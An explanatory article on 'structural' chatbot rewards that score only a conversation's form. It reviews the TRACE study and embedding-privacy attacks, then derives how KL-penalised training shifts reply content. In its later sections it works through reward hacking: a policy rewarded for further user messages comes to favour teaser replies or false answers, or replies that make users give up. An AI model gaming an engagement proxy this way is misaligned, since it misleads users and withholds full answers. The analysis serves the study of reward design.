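# What a policy learns when its reward ignores content and sees only interaction structure

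## What is a reward that sees only the form of a conversation?

A chatbot learns language from large amounts of text, but much of its manner comes from a later stage of training, in which developers score its replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. These scores usually depend on what the replies say. A *structural reward* is a score that depends only on the form of the conversation, so it does not measure whether an answer is true. It can use how long the messages are, how quickly they follow each other, how many the two sides exchange before the user stops, and how far the topic shifts.

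### Learning from a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why their printer fails halfway through every page. The reply could be about the Wi-Fi, the driver or the ink, and it could be short or long. The model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and this rule for assigning probabilities is called a *policy*. A *reward* is a number that rates a reply or a whole conversation. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces replies, each reply gets a reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. If replies about the driver keep scoring 0.9 and replies about the Wi-Fi keep scoring 0.2, the policy will eventually produce mostly replies about the driver.

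People cannot rate every reply during training. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements and fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Its output is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the real goal, and it contains errors. A policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit those errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The usual precaution is a *KL penalty*. Developers keep a copy of the model as it was before this training, the *reference policy*, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. Training then maximises

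average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the charge. The KL term is the average, over replies that π produces, of the logarithm of π's probability for the reply divided by π₀'s. If the reference policy blamed the Wi-Fi one time in ten and the new policy does so four times in ten, each such reply adds ln 4, about 1.39, to that average. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, and a smaller one leaves the optimiser freer to chase reward. The charge applies to any change in behaviour, whether or not the reward has anything to do with it.

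### Why anyone would score form

Human ratings cost money, and users rarely volunteer them. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 explicit dislikes (0.16%), but 10,337 cases of users repeating themselves. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used behaviour of this kind in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* so that they could learn from ordinary users without paying annotators.

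One could instead have a language model judge from the transcript whether the user was happy, but this works less well than one might expect. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models an equal mix of well-received and badly received replies, so guessing would score 50%. The best model without special training got 75.3% right and identified only 61.5% of the bad replies. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dissatisfaction that ChatGPT users reported themselves can be detected in what they wrote next. The best methods reached about 33% on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8%. The dataset is small (107 dialogues), but the results bear on structural rewards because some of the evidence of dissatisfaction seems to lie in the change between messages. A detector that looks for unusual embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts) scored 20.0% on the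 user's latest message alone and 32.8% when it also had the message before it.

The remaining motive is privacy. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) present TRACE, a system that predicts satisfaction from the shape of a conversation, and describe its features as "content-agnostic" and "inherently privacy-preserving". Whether the features have these properties depends on how the shape is computed from the conversation.

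### A conversation as a set of measurements

The usual tool for measuring how far a conversation's subject has moved is the *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained model produces from a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a clear meaning. A simplified example could have just three, representing how much a text concerns printing, networking and shopping.

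The user asks why the printer fails halfway through every page (5, 0, 0). Two seconds later the model answers, in 16 words, that the Wi-Fi is probably weak and the printer should be closer to the router (4, 3, 0). Twelve seconds after that the user objects, in eight words, that the printer is connected by cable and still fails (3, 4, 0). Three seconds later the model replies, in 14 words, that a new printer costs about 80 dollars and offers to compare some (3, 0, 4), after which the user closes the window.

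*Cosine distance* compares the directions of two such lists. For the opening question and the first reply, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 5×4 + 0×3 + 0×0 = 20. Dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths, 5 × 5 = 25, gives 0.8, and subtracting that from 1 gives a distance of 0.2. In this example, the distance ranges from 0 for texts whose lists point the same way to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

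The embeddings of a conversation's turns, taken in order, form a path called its *embedding trajectory*. Gooding and Grefenstette list formulas for thirty features of paths and timings. The table gives the printer dialogue's values for one feature from each main family, plus reply length. Here d is cosine distance, T₁ to T₄ are the four messages, and G, also at (5, 0, 0), is the embedding of the user's stated goal of getting the printer working.

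| Family | Formula | Printer dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Length | average words per model reply | (16 + 14) / 2 = 15 |
| Turn count | number of messages | 4 |
| Timing | median gap between messages | median of 2, 12 and 3 = 3 seconds |
| Topic drift | d(average of all messages, G) | 0.12 |
| Embedding movement | average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₁) | (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.29 |

The choice of formula matters a good deal even within a family. Drift looks small at 0.12 because averaging brings the messages closer together, but the final reply alone is 0.40 from the goal.

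To turn these numbers into a reward, someone has to decide whether four messages is good or bad, and a short conversation can mean that the printer was repaired or that the user gave up. Different rules can also give the same reply opposite labels. The assistant's first reply blames the Wi-Fi, although the printer runs on a cable, and the user answers twelve seconds later with eight words. Pang and colleagues tried several rules for labelling a reply from what the user does next. This reply counts as good if the user only has to write back, or has to write at least five words, but as bad if the minimum is 20. Hong and colleagues' rule, Skim, flags a reply as poorly received when the user answers within 30 seconds and the delay in seconds divided by the reply's length in characters is below 0.15. If the first reply has 87 characters, the ratio is 12/87, or 0.14, and Skim flags it. Hong and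 colleagues tuned the threshold on a Chinese assistant, so it may not carry over to English characters.

### Form as input and form as target

Rewards of this family come in two designs, and the word "structural" applies to a different part of each.

With *structural input*, the scorer receives only the form of a conversation. TRACE uses this kind of scorer, a random forest (a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees) that predicts satisfaction from the list of features. Gooding and Grefenstette fitted it to users' ratings on a five-point scale. Those users had read the answers, so what they thought of the content influenced their ratings. But the fitted scorer gives the same score to any two conversations with the same features, whatever the messages said.

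With a *structural target*, the scorer reads the words of a conversation but predicts a feature of its form. Pang and colleagues trained a text classifier on data from the public chatbot BlenderBot, including 3.1 million bot messages. It takes the conversation so far plus a candidate reply, and estimates whether the user will write back, or write back at some length. This scorer can distinguish an answer about the printer driver from one about the Wi-Fi, but it will favour the correct one only if correct answers happen to draw more replies. For printer advice the opposite seems likely, since a user whose printer works again has little reason to write back.

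A structural-input scorer may have the right target, satisfaction, but its input doesn't contain the information needed to detect a false answer. A structural-target scorer does receive the text, so its weakness is instead that it measures something other than satisfaction.

Some rewards are formulas that a designer writes by hand instead of fitting them to human ratings. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that encodes the designer's idea of good timing for voice assistants that can listen and talk at once. For each short window of conversation, the formula takes the times when the assistant speaks and adds up separate terms for timing events, including backchannels (a listener's "mm-hm").

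### Who has to move for the number to move

A *policy-side feature* depends only on the policy's own output. Reply length is the clearest example, because the policy can raise it just by writing more. A *user-side feature* depends on what the person does next, such as replying, writing at length or leaving. The policy can raise it only by producing text that changes what people do.

Many features depend on both the policy and the user. In the printer dialogue, embedding movement is averaged over three steps. The policy made the steps of 0.20 and 0.64, with its replies about the router and about shopping, and the user made the step of 0.04. Since the policy produced nearly all of the movement, a reward for low movement would mostly train it to stay close to whatever the user had just said. The number of turns depends more on the user, though a policy can raise it by ending each reply with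 a question.

The distinction also affects what training requires. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the model's reply has no effect on the next prompt. Reply length can be measured in this set-up, but there is no user who could write back. A developer who wants to reward the model when the user writes back needs real conversations, a simulated user, or a classifier like the one that Pang and colleagues built, which predicts the user's behaviour from the text.

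### How free of content is form?

Embeddings retain much of the text they are made from, so a company that deletes its transcripts but stores the embeddings still holds much of what was said. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and Shmatikov, 2023) showed that an attacker who has only the embedding of a sentence can often reconstruct the sentence. One model guesses the text, the attacker embeds the guess, and a second model corrects it based on how far its embedding is from the target. The attacker repeats this correction over several rounds. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the attack on current commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing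 spaces.

A structural scorer, however, normally receives distances rather than embeddings, and distances contain less information. Rotating all the points of a conversation together leaves every distance between them unchanged, so a chat about soup could in principle produce the same distances as the one about the printer. Distances reveal more about the content when they are measured from known points. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019), a study of face recognition, shows that distances to n known embeddings are enough to recover an unknown embedding of n numbers. The OpenAI embedding has 1,536 numbers, so one distance to a known goal reveals little, but a log of distances to a couple of thousand reference texts could reveal the whole embedding.

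Embedding distance also responds to what a conversation is about, when we want it to respond to how the conversation unfolds. *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) tested whether similarity measures could pick, out of two conversations, the one that unfolded like a third. Cosine similarity between embeddings of whole transcripts was right 52% of the time when the topics matched and 50% when they differed, which is about chance. In a condition designed to mislead, it was right 2% of the time. A score that far below chance means the measure was responding to something other than dynamics, most likely topic. Because the test compared whole transcripts, it is weaker evidence about the small steps between turns, but those steps come from the same kind of embedding.

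The user's goal is an even clearer case. It is a sentence the user wrote, and any feature measured against it depends on whether the replies are about printers, so topic drift is partly a measure of content, though a crude one.

Even lengths and timings can reveal a conversation's subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded the sizes and arrival times of encrypted data packets while chatbots streamed their answers, and trained classifiers to spot questions about the legality of money laundering among thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a scale where 100% is perfect detection. The classifiers used a packet-by-packet record, which is far more detailed than an average word count, so the result does not carry over to a reward that uses only the average.

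"Content-free" is thus too strong a word for nearly every feature in the table. Most of these features reflect some content, but they don't measure whether a reply is correct. Two equally long and equally quick replies, one attributing a printer fault to the driver and the other to the ink, lie at almost the same distance from the user's goal, though only one of them may fix the printer.

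## Can the shape of a conversation show whether the user was satisfied?

A scorer that receives only the form of a conversation might predict how the user felt about it, even though it cannot determine whether a printer's driver or its ink was at fault. When a conversation goes badly, people repeat themselves, change the subject or give up, which affects turn counts, timings and distances. TRACE directly tests whether such measurements are enough to predict a user's rating.

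### How much a transcript reveals

The argument for looking at a conversation's form begins with the difficulty of judging satisfaction from its text. Gooding and Grefenstette cite a very large study of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), which found that text classifiers agreed only marginally with human ratings of satisfaction. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to "the inherent difficulty of inferring the user's latent satisfaction from text alone". But the human ratings were also unreliable. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, the team checked its classifiers on only 149 public conversations, and the people who labelled interaction quality agreed with each other at 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A classifier can hardly match labels that people cannot reproduce, so the result is weak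 evidence about classifiers. It is somewhat better evidence that outsiders struggle to judge someone else's satisfaction from a transcript.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had better labels, because the 90 users in its data had themselves rated the 6,474 replies they received. Language models acting as general-purpose judges produced scores that correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Giving the judge worked examples or a detailed rubric made little difference. The correlation reached 0.36 when the judge had a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences, and a much simpler method that reuses the same user's earlier scores reached 0.33. Much of the difference between a 3 and a 4 seems to depend on the individual user's standards, which neither a single transcript nor its shape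 reveals.

### The TRACE experiment

For TRACE, a crowdsourcing company collected about 2,100 conversations between participants and an AI assistant, averaging 8.7 turns. Participants chose a label for the kind of task, described their goal in their own words and rated their satisfaction on the five-point scale. Average ratings in the six largest task groups ran from 2.42 to 2.77, below the midpoint of 3, which means many of the study's comparisons are between two conversations with low ratings.

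For each of 76 users, Gooding and Grefenstette fitted the random forest on other people's conversations, then tested it on pairs of conversations that this user had rated differently, 5,423 pairs across all users. The forest scored each conversation separately, and a prediction was correct if the conversation with the higher rating also got the higher score. Comparing a user's conversations only with each other prevents differences between generous and strict raters from distorting the result.

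The forest ranked 68.20% of pairs correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. A language model that received the full transcript ranked 70.04% correctly, and a hybrid of the two reached 80.17%. The forest's accuracy also varied less from user to user than the language model's.

Gooding and Grefenstette found no significant difference between the forest, which used structure, and the language model, which used the transcript (p = 0.24), but this does not show that the two are equally good. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with the language model being anywhere from about five points better than the forest to about one point worse.

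The comparison also favours the forest, which was trained on these participants' ratings, while the language model got only a prompt. The model had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 5, so it must often have given both conversations in a pair the same score. Gooding and Grefenstette do not specify how they counted such ties. If ties counted as errors or were broken at random, the transcript's accuracy is lower than it would have been on a finer scale, and the hybrid could gain several points just by using structure to break ties.

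The prompt also made fairly basic use of the text, because the language model had to rate the whole transcript in one pass without reasoning first. Gooding and Grefenstette chose this to match the cheap automatic raters that companies run at scale, and they accept that a turn-by-turn assessment might do better. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) had already used language models more elaborately, to extract signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction from conversations. They argued that models built on hand-made features or embeddings fall short at finding patterns that generalise. TRACE's comparison doesn't include a method like theirs.

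Even so, the two scorers seem to pick up different things. They disagreed on 38.7% of pairs. Ignoring ties, exactly one is right whenever they disagree, so we can estimate that both were right on 50% of pairs, only the language model on 20%, only the forest on 18%, and neither on 12%. Always choosing the correct scorer when they disagree would therefore give about 88% accuracy, and the hybrid achieves most of that gain. Gooding and Grefenstette call the signals "fundamentally orthogonal", which is a little strong. Scorers with independent errors would have disagreed on about 43% of pairs, so these scorers' errors overlap somewhat.

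The results by task show the same pattern. In creativity and brainstorming, the forest was right 74.4% of the time and the language model 67.5%. In accessibility support, the language model did better, at 75.1% to the forest's 70.6%, perhaps because users there stated more openly whether they were satisfied. But the brainstorming group contains only 176 conversations, and Gooding and Grefenstette give no margins of error for these figures.

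### Which features go with satisfaction

A random forest is hard to interpret, so Gooding and Grefenstette also ran a regression for each feature, with a separate baseline for each user. Each coefficient is the change in rating associated with an increase of 1 in the feature. Embedding distances usually differ by much less than 1, which is why their coefficients look so large.

| Name in the study | What the formula measures | Coefficient | Higher-rated conversations had |
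|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | count of turns | −0.08 | fewer turns |
| Max model self-similarity | similarity of the two most alike model replies | −5.00 | less repetition |
| Avg. model turn duration | seconds per model turn | +0.02 | longer model turns |
| Avg. model distance from user | distance of each reply from the message it answers | −1.33 | replies closer to the user's message |
| Model adherence to goal | average distance of replies from the stated goal | +2.54 | replies further from the goal |
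| User self-consistency | distance between the user's successive messages | +1.55 | users who moved around more |
| Semantic cohesion | similarity of the user's messages to the conversation so far | −3.04 | user messages less like what came before |

Conversations with five more turns had ratings about 0.4 lower. Ratings were also about 0.4 lower when the similarity between the model's two most similar replies was 0.08 higher. Neither result is surprising, because users need more attempts when they aren't getting anywhere, and a model that can't produce a better answer repeats its last one.

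Surprisingly, model turns that were ten seconds longer were associated with ratings about 0.2 higher, even though Gooding and Grefenstette illustrate this feature with a dialogue in which the user complains that the assistant takes too long to answer. Longer answers presumably take longer to produce, so duration may be a proxy for answer length. The study cannot separate the two because none of its thirty features counts words.

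Several of the names are misleading. "Model adherence to goal" is an average distance from the goal, so its positive coefficient means that users gave higher ratings when the replies were further from what they had said they wanted. "User self-consistency" is a distance too. Features with "distance" in their names also have positive coefficients (+1.80 for the closest reply's distance from the goal and +1.62 for the last reply's), so the explanation is probably not that the features were coded as similarities and the formulas misprinted. The paper's commentary does not always match the signs of the coefficients. Gooding and Grefenstette describe satisfying conversations in accessibility support and information seeking as goal-oriented, although the coefficients for average distance from the goal in those categories are +5.72 and +6.53.

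Semantic cohesion has the opposite problem. Its formula measures similarity and its coefficient is negative, which means more cohesion goes with lower satisfaction, but Gooding and Grefenstette write that "more cohesion consistently equals higher satisfaction". Either that sentence or the table must contain an error. The table seems more likely to be correct, because the negative sign fits the neighbouring coefficients. Ratings were also higher when users' messages were further from the model's previous reply (+3.22) and from their own previous message.

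If the table is right, satisfied users get a reply that stays close to their message and then move on. For example, someone whose printer works again asks about paper sizes, while someone whose printer still fails asks about the printer again. Staying near the goal would then be a sign that the user has not reached it. The study did not test this explanation, which nevertheless accounts for more of the coefficients than the idea that users reward focus.

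### Sweet spots and differences between tasks

A single coefficient assumes that more of a feature is always better or always worse, so Gooding and Grefenstette also fitted curves. For some features, including the median gap between turns, ratings are highest at a middle value and lower on either side. The distance between the user's first message and the first reply does little harm until it passes a certain point, after which ratings fall.

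Gooding and Grefenstette also looked at pairs of features. Ratings were lowest when a good first reply preceded an erratic conversation, and highest when a poor first reply preceded a stable one. Ratings were also low when users kept to one line of inquiry and the replies became less and less relevant. For this last pair, they report an effect size of 12.03, defined as the difference in satisfaction between the highest and lowest points of the fitted surface. Ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4, so the surface must extend well beyond any possible rating, probably in corners with few or no conversations. The effect size is therefore not a good measure of how much users care.

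The pattern changes with the task. In troubleshooting, ratings were 0.11 lower for each extra turn and 0.43 lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance between the reply and the user's message. In casual conversation, ratings were about 0.74 *higher* for each 0.1 increase in embedding movement, a link that does not appear in troubleshooting. In brainstorming, the only significant linear effect was for the duration of model turns, but ratings had significant curved relationships with the user's own movement and the final distance from the goal.

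Brainstorming's small sample cannot fully explain its sparse result, because information seeking has even fewer conversations, 142, and yields eleven straight-line effects. Across all thirty features and six task groups, about nine straight-line effects would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were real, and Gooding and Grefenstette report no correction for this. The stronger effects, such as those of turns and repetition, are very unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the weaker ones may be.

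### How much of the signal is length?

Many of these features depend on conversation length. A chat with two model replies has one pair to compare for repetition, and a chat with five has ten, so the most similar pair will tend to be more similar in the longer chat even if the assistant behaves identically. Each regression covers one feature and does not adjust for length, so part of the repetition effect could be the turn-count effect measured a second time.

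Differences in conversation length can matter a great deal. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) used embedding trajectories to predict the outcome of another kind of conversation. It scored 0.991 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.65 to 0.70 among conversations of equal length. TRACE's conversations vary less in length, so its accuracy may well drop less in such a test. But Gooding and Grefenstette report neither a test at equal length nor the accuracy of predictions from turn count alone, so we can't tell how much the geometry contributes to the 68.20%.

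A test by Jung and colleagues gives further reason to doubt that embedding distances capture much of a conversation's dynamics. Plain embedding similarity did no better than chance at identifying which of two conversations unfolded like a third. Their own measure uses a language model to write out the sequence of moves in a conversation, such as a sarcastic reply followed by an attempt to calm things down, and looks for the same sequence in the other transcript. It was right 92% of the time when topics matched and 94% when they differed. The test used simulated online debates, so it is weak evidence about satisfaction with an assistant, but it suggests that the patterns people recognise as dynamics are largely in the wording, and that TRACE's features pick up something coarser.

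### The path of a model's internal states

Other work also treats a conversation as a path, but each point is a *hidden state*, the long list of numbers that a layer inside the language model produces as it processes text. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records one hidden state per turn, from a middle layer at the end of the user's message, and examines whether the path differs between tasks the model completes and tasks it fails.

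They used two measurements. *Temporal curvature* compares the direction of each step with that of the step before. If hₜ is the hidden state at turn t and vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ is the latest step, then

curvature = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖)

which is the number that cosine distance subtracts from 1, computed here for two steps instead of two texts. Suppose the state had only two numbers and moved from (0, 0) to (2, 0). Going on to (3, 0) would give a curvature of 1, turning off to (2, 1) would give 0, and going back to (1, 0) would give −1. The second measurement, *variance slope*, is the rate at which the points visited so far spread out as turns accumulate.

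Across mathematics, coding and simulated customer service, failed attempts had more negative curvature than successful ones, meaning their paths doubled back more. The difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 and appeared in all six combinations of task and model. Failed attempts also spread out less, though not significantly so for airline customer service. Length is a confounder here too, because failed attempts ran longer, and longer paths bend more whatever the outcome. Liang and colleagues take one state per turn and number the turns consistently, which they consider enough to correct for this. But their main comparison averages curvature over each whole attempt, so late turns that only the longer attempts reach still affect it.

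Liang and colleagues then used the geometric measurements to decide when their customer-service agents should switch on a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Average success rose from 24.1% without any thinking to 39.6%, with 11.2% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process). Most of that gain came from thinking on the first two turns, which the geometric versions also did and which averaged 34.9% on its own. Thinking on every turn averaged 35.3%. The geometry thus added about five points.

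It is also unclear whether those five points come from catching failures. One version switched thinking on when the spread was growing quickly, which had been a mark of *successful* attempts, and it still averaged 38.1%. A control that switched thinking on at random turns would have helped to settle this, but Liang and colleagues do not include one.

The signal differs from TRACE's in ways that matter for rewards. Hidden states contain information about the conversation's content, so they are not structural in the sense used here, and recording them requires access to the model's internals. Liang and colleagues predicted whether the task ended correctly, which they checked against reference answers without asking any user. They used the signal to decide when an unchanged model should reason, not to reward the model for producing paths of a certain shape.

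### From predicting ratings to rewarding replies

Gooding and Grefenstette also did not train a policy on TRACE. They recognise that what matters is whether people would like the conversations such training produces, but their experiment only ranks conversations that were finished before the scorer existed. It shows that the scorer can often identify a satisfying conversation, but not whether a model trained to maximise its score would have more of them.

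The test pairs are also the wrong kind for training. Gooding and Grefenstette describe the scores as compatible with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, but their test pairs are whole conversations, often on different subjects. Suppose a user had an easy chat about recipes and a frustrating one about a printer. A scorer can rank these correctly because the printer problem was harder, and still be no use for choosing between two replies about the printer. Gooding and Grefenstette point out that average ratings barely differ between kinds of task, so the forest cannot have relied on the task category alone, but problems within a category can still vary in difficulty.

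The goal features measure distances from a goal the user has written down. Ordinary users don't write one, so a deployed system would have to infer it. The study's participants may have written their goals after the conversation, since the one example in the paper begins "I wanted the model to". A goal written in hindsight could reflect how the conversation went.

The biggest problem is that a feature that predicts satisfaction may stop predicting it once a policy is rewarded for changing that feature. Long conversations got low ratings in this sample, most plausibly because the assistant had failed and users kept trying. A policy rewarded for short conversations could solve problems faster, but it could also discourage users from asking again, and the turn count would fall either way. The random forest was also fitted to conversations with only one assistant, whose users were mostly dissatisfied.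 As training changes the policy's behavior, its conversations may become unlike any in that sample, and a random forest can't extrapolate to them. It always predicts an average of the ratings it was fitted on, so an unfamiliar conversation gets the score of whichever familiar ones fall in the same leaves of the trees.

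## What happens to content that the reward cannot see?

A policy that earns more reward for long replies will write longer replies, but it is harder to predict whether its answers will become more or less accurate. For an idealised version of KL-penalised training, we can prove that the policy shifts probability between forms and leaves the mix of content within each form unchanged. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, and experiments with rewards that ignore correctness give some idea of how far.

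### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one prompt, and suppose that the policy can assign any probability to each possible reply y. Written out in full, the training objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π₀ is again the reference policy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, start from an equivalent objective and describe training under it as redistributing probability within the starting model. The redistribution has a simple formula. Because r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

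−β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their total. Dividing by Z gives a proper policy, which we can call π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. It multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(r(y)/β) and then rescales, so two replies with the same reward keep their old odds relative to each other.

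Now suppose the reward depends only on a reply's form s. Every reply of that form gets the same multiplier, and so does the form's total probability. When we divide one by the other, the multiplier cancels:

π*(y | s) = π*(y) / π*(s) = π₀(y) / π₀(s) = π₀(y | s)

If seven in ten of the reference policy's long replies blame the printer's driver, seven in ten of the trained policy's long replies will too, even though the trained policy produces more long replies. "Form" here covers everything the scorer can distinguish, so if the scorer uses topic drift, replies share a form only if they drift equally far.

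Average quality can still change, because some forms may contain better replies than others. Let q(s) be the average quality of the reference policy's replies of form s, and let w(s) = e^(r(s)/β) / Z be the factor by which that form's probability grows or shrinks. Then

change in average quality = covariance of w(s) and q(s) under π₀

Quality rises if the forms that earn more reward were already better, and falls if they were worse. It always stays between the average quality of the worst form and that of the best.

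### A reward for long replies

Suppose 60% of the reference policy's replies to a question are short and 40% are long. Short replies are correct 80% of the time and long ones 60%, so overall accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%. A long reply earns a reward of 1, a short one earns 0, and β is 0.5.

The multiplier is e^(1/0.5), about 7.39, for long replies and 1 for short ones. This gives long replies a weight of 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 and short ones a weight of 0.6. Dividing by the total, 3.56, gives long replies 83% of the probability. Accuracy falls to 0.17 × 80% + 0.83 × 60%, about 63%. The drop comes entirely from the policy writing more long replies, which were already wrong more often than short ones.

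If long replies are instead the ones that are correct 80% of the time, the same reward raises accuracy from 68% to about 77%. A smaller β makes both effects larger:

| β | Share of long replies | Accuracy if long replies are worse | Accuracy if long replies are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 40% | 72% | 68% |
| 2 | 52% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 64% | 67% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 63% | 77% |
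| 0.2 | 99% | 60% | 80% |

The correlation that matters is among replies to the same prompt, and it can have the opposite sign from the correlation across a whole dataset. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 80% of replies are short, and 90% of the short replies and 95% of the long ones are correct. On hard questions, only 20% of replies are short, and 40% of the short replies and 50% of the long ones are correct. Long replies are more accurate on both kinds of question. In the pooled data, however, short replies are correct 80% of the time and long ones 59%, because most long replies are to hard questions. A developer who looked only at the pooled figures would expect a reward for length to lower accuracy, but with β = 0.5 it raises accuracy from 69.5% to 71.5%.

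### When the reward depends on the user's reaction

With a user-side feature, what counts is the reward that a reply earns on average over the ways users might react to it. Calling this average r̄(y), we get

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r̄(y)/β) / Z

In a conversation with several turns to go, r̄ also includes the rewards expected from later turns, minus the KL charges for later replies.

Suppose the reward is 1 if the user sends another message. A full answer gets another message 30% of the time, and a partial answer that ends in a teaser ("there's one setting most people overlook") gets one 70% of the time. The reference policy uses the teaser in 20% of its replies, and β is 0.2. The teaser's weight is 0.2 × e^(0.7/0.2) = 6.62 and the full answer's is 0.8 × e^(0.3/0.2) = 3.59, so the teaser's share rises to 6.62 / (6.62 + 3.59), about 65%. The share of replies that get another message rises from 38%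 to 56%.

In this example, the reward affects content even though the scorer has no access to the text. The scorer detects only whether a message arrived, but the user read the reply, and its content influenced whether they wrote back. The reward therefore affects any content that changes the measured reaction, and no other. If users can't tell a true answer from a false one, both get the same reactions, and the reward doesn't change the odds of one relative to the other.

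If users react differently to true and false answers, the reward can favour either. For example, a false answer about the printer might draw another message 70% of the time, because the printer still fails, and a true one 30% of the time. These are the same rates as in the teaser, so rewarding another message would raise the share of false answers from 20% to 65%. Rewarding *no* further message would cut it to about 3%, but would also favour any reply that makes users give up. If users discover the error only a week later, the conversation contains no reaction to it, and neither reward changes the share of false answers.

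All of this treats users' reaction rates as fixed, and over a longer period a policy might change those too.

### Two theorems about incomplete rewards

Under the KL penalty, training does not change content that makes no difference to the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a theorem with a much worse result under different assumptions. It describes the world by a list of attributes, and people's utility increases whenever any one of them increases. The attributes share a limited resource, so raising one leaves less for the others, and each has a minimum value. The proxy for utility increases with every attribute it includes but omits at least one. If optimising this proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

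The optimiser lowers each omitted attribute to its minimum because doing so doesn't reduce the proxy and frees resources for raising an included attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which continued optimisation makes overall utility arbitrarily low.

Whether this applies to a chatbot depends on whether quality and reward compete. A reply can be both long and correct, so length and accuracy need not compete. But if users stop writing once they have what they need, complete answers do compete with a high rate of further messages. The theorem also includes no penalty for moving away from a starting point. With such a penalty, the omitted attribute would usually stop above its minimum.

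Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* for a given set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy's average value while lowering the true reward's. If the set contains every policy, including all stochastic ones, the pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

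A structural reward fails this test when the goal is correct answers. If two policies produce the same forms equally often, they receive the same structural reward, even if one gives true answers and the other gives false ones. If the policy with false answers then shifts slightly towards a form that the reward scores higher, it receives more reward than the truthful policy, although its answers are still far less accurate.

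Hackability only means that a harmful change *exists*. The reward for length is hackable even in the version of the example where it raises accuracy to 77%, but KL-penalised training from that starting point would not reach the policies that exploit it. Skalse and colleagues' result also depends on such a rich set of policies. For a finite set, they show that a proxy can differ from the true reward without being hackable.

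### Where the derivation stops holding

The derivation depends on the penalty. Without it, any policy that writes only long replies gets the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same long, false reply, so the objective no longer determines the content. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when several actions tie for the best value, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only optimal action. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 tied actions, such a change moves 99% of the probability to that one action.

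A structural reward produces many ties of this kind, because all replies with the highest-reward form receive the same reward. A strong enough KL penalty makes these ties harmless. At β = 0.5, an accidental bonus of 0.01 for one reply multiplies its odds against the others by e^0.02, or about 1.02. At β = 0.001, the factor is about 22,000. Xu also proves that rewarding a policy for keeping its choices varied (entropy regularisation) restores stability but makes the policy more random. A KL penalty also restores stability, but it pulls the policy towards the reference policy instead of a uniform distribution.

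Stopping training early can have some of the penalty's effect, so even unpenalised training need not go straight to the extreme. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a training step as multiplying each token's probability by an exponential of how well replies containing it scored. If the same rule applied to whole replies, k steps of size η without a penalty would produce exactly the policy that is optimal under a penalty with β = 1/(kη).

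A more basic problem is that the derivation assumes the model can reach π* exactly. A language model may be unable to do this because it produces all its replies from the same weights. An update that makes long replies more likely also changes what those replies contain.

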